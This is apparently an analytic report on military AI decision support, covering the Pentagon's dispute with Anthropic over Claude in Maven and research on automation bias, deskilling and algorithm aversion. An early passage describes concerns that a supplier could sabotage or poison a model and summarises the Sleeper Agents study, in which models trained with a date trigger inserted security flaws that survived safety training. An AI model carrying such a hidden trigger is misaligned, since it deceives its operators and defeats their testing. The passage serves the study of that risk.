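Maven's best-documented loss of a component came from a contract dispute. Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Manson and Eastland's *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk*.

In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them, or the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, even though the second implied that the Pentagon needed it. Anthropic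 refused, and on 27 February Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would phase out Claude within six months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, while Maven was still using Claude.

Emil Michael of the Pentagon argued in a memo that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Fortune (2026) reported that Michael also worried a rogue developer might "poison the model" to make it give false answers.

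Anthropic answered that it only hands over a finished model. It said that after the handover it cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and that any update requires training a replacement. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had not rebutted this evidence. By then, government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In August, Lin struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism.

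A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader law. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law covered a supplier that openly enforces its contract (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November.

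The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the engineering than on the law. A supplier in Anthropic's position cannot switch off a delivered model during a battle, but it can change the next version or decline to provide one. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, which would catch many changes but might miss a deliberate, hidden one. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a test that never mentioned 2024 would have missed it. Lin saw no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage Claude, and every other supplier of such models could in principle sabotage its own.

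### How long the replacement took

In March, Joe Saunders, who heads the military contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said recertification could take months. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven because some of its prompts and automated workflows depended on Anthropic's tools. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, while others delayed the change, hoping for a settlement, according to Air Force Times (2026).

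The change went faster than Saunders expected but slower than Hegseth had ordered. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, just over seven months after Hegseth's order, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people told the BBC that staff were still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. They described it as embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account.

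Maven's users now have ChatGPT and Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. Michael said the users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. In March an IT contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither remark can replace published error rates on military tasks.

Michael had already admitted the dependence on one supplier. He called it a mistake regardless of who was right in the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind its rivals. Anthropic did not defend the dependence, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lockheed Martin expected little disruption to its work because it did not depend on any single model vendor, Military Times reported in *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’*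 (2026).

Having several models makes it easier to replace one of them, but the Pentagon has diversified only the models. Maven's users still reach the new ones through Palantir's platform, so having both ChatGPT and Grok would not help if that platform failed.

### An outage and a false picture compared

Staff usually notice an outage within minutes and look for another way to work, while the damage from a false picture grows until somebody happens to find the error:

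wrong nominations = nominations per day × share affected × days until discovery

To use invented figures, suppose a command handles 50 target nominations a day and a corrupted feed makes 4% of them wrong. That produces two wrong nominations a day, or 60 if nobody notices for a month. A full day's outage would delay 50 nominations without making any of them wrong. An outage can kill people too, for instance if a unit loses track of friendly troops or misses a warning of an attack, but the harm is usually easier to limit.

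Some outages are harder to notice. If one feed drops out, the map may keep showing the last position it received, so a convoy that left an hour ago still appears to be at the crossroads. Displaying a timestamp with each position would help, provided it shows when the position was observed, not when the screen last refreshed.

A fallback that works in an outage may still fail against deception. Soldiers who copy the tablet's map onto a whiteboard can keep working when the network goes down, but they will also have copied any decoys shown as real targets.

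## Why people stop checking reliable machines

Engineers often automate a job because a machine does it better than a person, and then ask the person to check the machine's work. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this tends to go wrong. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators watched a control system and took over in emergencies. An officer who reviews target nominations has much the same job.

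Bainbridge called it an impossible task for an operator to monitor a computer that weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster. Nobody can check the computer's decisions as it makes them, so the operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. If a plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what the operator should judge them against.

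Watching for rare faults is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance research from 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect the faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. The classic way to make operators look was to have them copy the readings into a log, but Bainbridge objected that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

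When the machine fails, the person who takes over is poorly prepared. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has been watching a screen where little happens lacks that feel and is out of practice. Yet an emergency requires more skill than usual, because something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

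### Attention goes where it pays

Bainbridge argued from reasoning and examples. Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested part of her argument. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

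For some participants, the share of malfunctions that the routine caught was constant, either high or low. For the others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the routine had missed. Overall, they caught about 33% of these, compared with 82% for people with the variable routine.

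Participants at the low constant level had a routine that missed a lot, so its quality alone cannot explain why they stopped checking it. A routine that behaves consistently, even a mediocre one, seems to give people little reason to look at it again.

In a second experiment, people who only had to monitor the system caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. So the participants in the first experiment were able to spot failures, but looking for them meant taking their eyes off the steering and the fuel, which always needed correcting, to check automated gauges that usually showed nothing wrong. An officer who might check a single nomination thoroughly on a free afternoon may not do so while also handling a radio, a chat window and 40 more nominations.

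The simulated routine failed far more often than any equipment an airline would accept. People who see a failure once a year would probably check even less often, though a two-hour experiment cannot show this.

Failures were rarer in an example from driving. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person in the driver's seat was there to watch the road and take over if necessary, but was looking at a phone. The car had driven itself along the same route dozens of times. Uber had originally put two people in each test car, but had cut this to one a few months before the crash.

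### Missed events and wrong advice

Parasuraman and colleagues compared different kinds of automation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked whether people would do better with none. They split 80 students into two groups, and each student flew eight short simulated flights. Both groups had to keep the aircraft on target with a joystick, press a button when they passed points on a map, and respond when a gauge entered its red zone. One group also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

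The researchers told the students who had the aid that it could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events. Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation* that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, while those without it missed 0.18. Such misses are called errors of omission. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students followed it an average of 3.92 times, and only one student made none of these errors of commission.

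On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. Those who thought it made more mistakes tended to follow fewer of its wrong instructions. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

Even so, the group with the aid did better overall.

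| Events | Average number right with the aid | Average number right without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The value of such an aid depends on how often it fails and how much those failures matter. The aid raised the students' success rate by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 when it was not. If all mistakes are equally bad and people behave the same way at other failure rates, the aid does more good than harm as long as it fails on fewer than about one event in five. If a mistake made when the aid fails is ten times as bad as any other mistake, that threshold drops to about one event in 40. A force that judges a targeting system by the average accuracy of the decisions made with it in effect treats approving a strike on a clinic as no worse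 than overlooking a warehouse.

Skitka's next experiment tested whether a second person would help. In it, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with the second person helping to monitor the instruments while doing some arithmetic. The pairs missed about as many events and followed about as many wrong instructions as the students who worked alone. Telling students that they must verify the aid's output made no measurable difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the screen. Training about these particular errors reduced the average number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on the number of events they missed.

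With only 48 pairs and singles, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit from pairing. Still, two people who notice faults independently should have caught many more than one person. If each misses 40% of the silent events, independently of the other, a pair would miss only 16%.

These participants were students with little at stake, but professionals make the same errors. The evidence on whether experience protects them is mixed. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a standard category of cancer risk. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions and made some of them wrong. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time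 and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 20% and 46%.

Experience clearly helped, but radiologists who had read mammograms for many years still got more than half of these cases wrong. Kathleen Mosier, one of Skitka's co-authors, found in a study of airline pilots that those with more experience were more likely to miss events that the automation had not announced. Perhaps experience with a task makes people less prone to these errors but experience with a dependable machine makes them more prone, and pilots with thousands of hours have plenty of both.

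The effect of automation also depends on how much of the work it does. *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments and ranked automation from collecting information, through analysing it and choosing an action, to carrying the action out. When the machine did more, people performed better and had less to do in normal operation, but they performed worse when it failed and knew less about what was going on. The harm was most likely to appear when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action.

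A system like Maven works on both sides of this boundary between analysis and choice of action. It is analysing when it draws a yellow box around a vehicle, because the user still has to work out what the vehicle is doing there, but it is choosing an action when it ranks the aircraft that could attack the vehicle. Eighteen laboratory experiments cannot locate the boundary very precisely, but they suggest that an error rate measured on the yellow boxes is a poor guide to how people will treat the ranked list.

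### Losing the ability to check

A person can catch a machine's mistake only if they could have done that part of the work themselves. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. Written procedures could not replace them, since nobody can write one for every fault. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

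Endoscopy has produced some recent evidence of skill loss. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can now mark suspected ones on the video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced such a system. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

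A six-point drop in so short a time would be alarming if the AI caused it, but tiredness or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. The researchers did not assign doctors to use the AI at random, and the centres were doing many more colonoscopies by the end. The study also does not show what the doctors lost. They may have become worse at recognising adenomas, or they may have searched less carefully without the AI because they were used to it drawing their eyes to the right place. Either could happen to an analyst who has spent a year reviewing labelled drone footage.

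Short retraining might fix a lapse in searching, but knowledge that someone never had is harder to supply. The experienced radiologists in the mammography study had learned to read the images before AI suggestions were common, but analysts who join a headquarters now may learn to recognise a missile launcher from footage that a model has already labelled.

### Following a chatbot

Most of this research used aids that monitored gauges or classified images. Language models give fluent answers with reasons attached, which are more persuasive. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested how participants at the Wharton School's laboratory and online treated such answers when some were wrong.

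Researchers gave people seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer and a correct answer that takes some thought. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. One group worked alone. The other could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked, but didn't know that the researchers had instructed it to give the correct answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short explanation.

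In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who worked alone got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with a chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the problems, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time. They were also more confident than the people without a chatbot, averaging 77% against 65%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender".

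The 80% figure may overstate the chatbot's influence. The wrong answers were ones people tend to think of anyway, so some participants would have made the same mistake alone. Participants also chose when to consult the chatbot, and those who were stuck may have done so more. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the chatbot did harm, because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random.

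In a second experiment, half of the 485 participants had a limit of 30 seconds per problem. The limit barely changed how often they followed the chatbot's wrong answers (72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% without a limit), but it made them worse at finding the right answer themselves. On the problem they had to solve without the chatbot, 32.6% were right, compared with 46.9% of people without the limit. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and gave the correct one 6.2% of the time, about 12 points less than people without the limit. More of them rejected the wrong answer and then gave another wrong one, or ran out of time.

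This last result may be less worrying for targeting than for arithmetic, because an officer who doubts a nomination can refuse it without knowing what the building really is. However, the limit also made people follow the chatbot's correct answers less often, 67.4% of the time instead of 80.3%, so some of their refusals may have come from haste rather than good judgement.

In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether it was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while those without money or feedback rejected 20.0%. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart. This suggests that people can check more carefully when they have a reason to and can see the results. A targeting officer has a much stronger reason to check,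 but the feedback may take months, or never come if nobody investigates the strike.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies published since 2015. It traces automation bias to several interacting causes, including people's expertise, their knowledge of AI and how much work it takes to verify an answer. It also warns that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too technical or too simple. The wrong answers in the Wharton experiments all came with explanations.

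### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

At about noon on 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes later, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came apart, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's compass and speed. The estimate did not allow for the wind and sea, which were slowly pushing the ship west.

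The receiver chirped for one second and showed "DR" and "SOL" in small characters on its screen, but it was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat. The installers had never connected it to a louder alarm, although it had a switch for one. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. The autopilot kept steering by the false positions, and the crew did not notice for about 34 hours.

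The autopilot had an alarm for bad GPS data, which sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the position the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning. This had worked many times before, when the GPS signal was poor for a few minutes. But now the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings, so the two positions matched almost perfectly while both drifted away from the real one.

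The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master had instructed. They took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart always agreed with the map on the console. The master came to the bridge several times, looked at both and was satisfied. As with the logs Bainbridge had described, the officers wrote down the numbers without noticing the warning on the same small screen.

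They had other evidence of the ship's position from a second receiver, which used Loran-C, a navigation system based on radio stations on land. After the accident, this receiver showed the ship's position correctly. The chief officer said that he had compared the two receivers at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day and found them only about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with how far the ship had drifted by then. The second officer, who took over at 8 p.m., used Loran-C only as a backup in case the GPS failed. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

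At about 6:45 p.m., the chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles west of the entrance buoy. The glare of the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. When the master asked whether he had seen the entrance buoy, he said that the ship had passed it and did not mention that he had seen it only on radar.

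The next buoy never appeared, but the second officer told the master that he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had missed the buoy. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket Island and would not normally be visible from the shipping lanes. The lookouts later reported blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but took no action.

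A depth alarm might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but somebody had left it on the harbour setting of zero metres, so it could not go off. Crew on two fishing boats also saw a large cruise ship where such ships did not normally go, and one of them tried to radio it. The call did not sound urgent, and nobody has established whether the second officer heard it.

At 10:25 p.m. the Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket and 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue.

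The officers were still taking in other evidence, but both used the console map to decide what it meant. The chief officer looked for a buoy and found one, and the second officer heard every report from the lookouts. An analyst may misread drone video in a similar way because of a wrong map label. The red lights were independent of the GPS receiver and could have exposed its error, but only if the second officer had been willing to treat them as evidence that the map was wrong.

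### When it makes sense not to look

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the research in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), arguing that a missed failure does not show that an operator was complacent. Nobody can check everything, and constantly checking a dependable machine would waste time. Even an ideal observer has to look away sometimes and will occasionally miss a failure as a result. To call an operator complacent, a researcher must first work out how often the operator should have looked, then show that the operator looked less often.

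In the simplest case, a check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the item is wrong, d the probability that the check would reveal it, L the loss if nobody finds the error and c the cost of the check. Suppose that one nomination in 1,000 is wrong and that a ten-minute check catches 80% of errors. Checking all of them takes about 208 hours of work for each error caught. For strikes on clinics, most people would probably think that cheap.

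The objection is a good one against some of the early experiments, including that of Parasuraman and colleagues, which counted the failures people missed but not how often they looked. Later researchers took it into account. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had people run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers worked out which readings a person would need to confirm each diagnosis and recorded which ones people looked at. On average, people looked at fewer than they needed, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked less than the others.

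The Royal Majesty's officers also fall short of Moray and Inagaki's standard. They went to the chart room every hour to plot the ship's position, and the GPS and Loran-C receivers were both there. Comparing the two would have taken about a minute, and the ship was approaching one of the most dangerous stretches of the US coast.

The value of p is also harder to know than the formula suggests. If an officer has seen 300 correct nominations and no wrong ones, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. (Statisticians use 3/n as a rough upper limit, at 95% confidence, after n cases without a failure.) At 1,000 nominations a month, that could mean ten wrong ones. The rate can also change without warning. The GPS on the Royal Majesty had been dependable for more than three years, but the officers could not tell from that record that a cable had just separated. An enemy who plants decoys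 will try to raise the error rate.

Several people can each reasonably decide to check less and together check far too little. An analyst who knows that a lawyer and a commander will also see the nomination may think a quick look is enough. The lawyer and the commander can reason the same way about the analyst. Each is right that other safeguards exist, but overestimates how carefully the others are checking.

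### Whether complacency explains anything

In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study accidents and safety, argued that "complacency" often renames a bad outcome without explaining it. Investigators may say that an officer missed a warning because of complacency when their only evidence of complacency is the missed warning. No observation could prove such an explanation wrong, and it can stop them from looking for a better one.

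Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that the idea makes testable predictions, and they seem to be right about this. The 1993 experiment varied how the automated routine behaved, and participants' ability to catch its failures changed as a result. Skitka and colleagues gave an aid to some students but not others, and those with the aid missed more of the same events. Both experiments could have turned out differently, and neither required access to the participants' thoughts.

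Dekker and Hollnagel have a better case about accidents. The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation first among the probable causes of the grounding, along with poor training and poor design. But overreliance isn't needed to explain most of what happened. The warning lasted one second and came from another room. The officers had learned to rely on an alarm that had usually sounded when the GPS was unreliable, and nobody had taught them about the one fault it could not detect. The investigators also knew how the voyage ended, so the red lights seem much more obvious in their report than they would have on a routine evening watch.

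It is harder to excuse the second officer for telling the master he had seen a buoy that he had not seen. Neither a quiet alarm nor wandering attention explains that. Majesty Cruise Line let him go after the accident, but any replacement would have had the same alarm, which compared one dead-reckoning estimate with another, until somebody changed the equipment.

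## Do military decision-makers over-trust AI?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence missile system shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had misidentified, killing three people. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Data from the ship's Aegis combat system showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

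Patriot and Aegis work in similar ways, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). Both track aircraft and missiles by radar. Operators can identify each radar track themselves from its position, speed, electronic emissions and response to an automatic "friend or foe" radio query. They can also let the system identify the track, then either decide themselves whether to fire or let it fire unless someone stops it. When a person decides whether to fire, the system is in effect a decision-support system attached to a weapon.

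The Army and the Navy taught their crews to use these options differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgement, and crews knew Patriot had been considered a success in the 1991 Gulf War. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in 2005 and blamed a series of human and machine failures, including displays, software and procedures that did not suit the mission. In some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified track.

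The Navy relied more on people. Several sailors help identify an aircraft even when Aegis is in an automatic mode, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty. The Vincennes crew were also under extreme stress. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US warship, the USS Stark, the year before.

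The USS Vincennes case may be a poor example of algorithm aversion, though it is often cited as one. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the crew rejected the system's output. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If the crew misread a correct display under fire, they needed a clearer display rather than a reason to trust it.

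Two disasters cannot show which error is more common, because investigators study the day a crew shot down the wrong aircraft and rarely the days when a crew correctly followed or overruled the system. In experiments, researchers can count all of these outcomes.

### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

The largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 members of the public, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten harder rounds, with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

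In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the survey's AI knowledge questions correctly. The measure of how much people knew about AI also counted familiarity and experience, but the result is probably still more informative about beginners than about experts.

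Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft. Kahn and colleagues tested this in May 2025 by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger from the earlier survey who had attended university.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
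| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong, after adjustment for other differences | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The last three rows cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

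Cadets also changed their answers less often overall. The paper's text gives rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians, but its summary tables give 14% and 23%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. In both sets of figures, cadets switched a little over half as often as civilians.

Cadets also responded to the right information, which was how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They switched 8.5% of the time when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to them. The civilians paid little attention to either description.

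These results are encouraging, but the comparison is less fair than it looks. The civilians scored 52% in practice, about what they would have got by guessing between the two possible answers. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice from a machine of unknown quality. The cadets could recognise the aircraft, so they had a reason to keep their first answers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but a score from five rounds is a rough measure of skill.

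Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets all came from one American institution and 72% were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43% were men. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

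The paper also concludes that both groups were much more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, because they failed to switch to correct advice about 45% of the time. This figure is probably misleading. The researchers say it covers cases in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their totals of 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for civilians are about what one would expect if they had counted every easier round with AI advice. The advice was right in about half of those rounds. If they did count all of those rounds, the cadets "rejected" correct advice nearly nine out of ten times they received it, even though they could usually identify the aircraft themselves. Many presumably did not switch because they already agreed with the AI.

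### Soldiers approve strikes

Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel, where soldiers and officers have more reason to know about AI targeting. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion".

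*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral harm to civilians and their property, and it disappeared when participants had more detailed information about the target. The researchers found no automation bias, although Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

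The study seriously challenges the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. Its participants belonged to a military that uses such systems, and their task was much closer to real targeting than identifying aircraft in a survey is.

Approving fewer strike nominations from an AI than from a person is not necessarily a mistake. It is algorithm aversion, in the sense used here, only if the AI's information is at least as good. It also doesn't show that the participants checked enough. If half of the nominations from each source are sound, and officers approve 80% of human analysts' nominations and 70% of an AI's, they are more sceptical of the AI but still approve many bad nominations from both.

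The participants' caution also depended on knowing that a strike would harm civilians. In a real headquarters, that information may come from the same system that nominated the target. If the database lists a clinic as a warehouse, the estimate of civilian casualties will probably be low, and the officer will have less reason to be suspicious. People may therefore be less careful about strikes where the system has failed to flag a danger to civilians than about those it has correctly flagged.

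A survey of more senior officers also found that trust was conditional. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a hypothetical system at once to find out which ones affect people's answers. Officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was more precise, when people kept some control over it and when there was international oversight. The officers said which systems they would trust, but they did not have to accept or reject any advice.

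### Random advice and unhelpful labels

In two other experiments, which simulated decisions to shoot, the machine's advice had very different effects. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. Participants saw eight aerial images in succession for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each image marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

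A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participants at random. It had already told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. They could change their answer before choosing whether to fire. The researchers reminded them that errors could kill children, but never told them whether they or the robot had been right.

In the first experiment, 135 people from a university reversed their answers 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed. Their initial answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 people online reversed their answers 67.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. It made little difference whether the robot looked human. People reversed their answers 65.1% of the time even when a plain machine gave its advice as text.

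When the robot happened to agree with people's answers, their confidence also rose, by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. An analyst may feel the same reassurance when a target label matches their first impression, even if the label adds no new evidence.

Following the robot could have been sensible if it had been good at the task. Suppose a person is right with probability p and an adviser with probability q, their errors are independent, and there are only two possible answers. When they disagree, the probability that the adviser is right is

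q(1 − p) / (q(1 − p) + p(1 − q))

When a person who is right 72% of the time disagrees with an adviser who is right 90% of the time, the adviser is right in 78% of cases, and the person should usually switch. If the adviser answers at random, it is right in only 28% of their disagreements. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at this task well above their own, although they had seen no evidence that it was any good. Their main mistake was believing that the robot was better, since switching would have been reasonable if it were.

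The experiment did not require participants to be soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets. They designed it to make people unsure of their own memory, and average confidence in the first answer was only about 55%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that unsure people defer to a machine whose track record they don't know, but weak evidence of how often trained officers would do so.

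An experiment funded by the Australian Army had almost the opposite result. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers play a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon. Each officer watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, sometimes with a gun and sometimes with a camera or phone. They could shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels imitating a vision model's output, and some of those labels were wrong.

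Neither correct nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on the trainees. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes, perhaps partly because the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues limit the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see.

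That confidence was not always justified. In the sharper version of one set of clips, the published coefficients imply that trainees made the right decision about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when he had a camera, which means they shot most of the people carrying cameras. This assumes the researchers used a standard logit model, the usual choice for yes-or-no decisions. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes but had no detectable effect, which looks more like algorithm aversion than good judgement.

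With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. For the same clips, the estimated effect of a correct label was zero, but the margin of error was wide. A correct label could have cut the odds of a right decision by a third or raised them by half, compared with the average clip.
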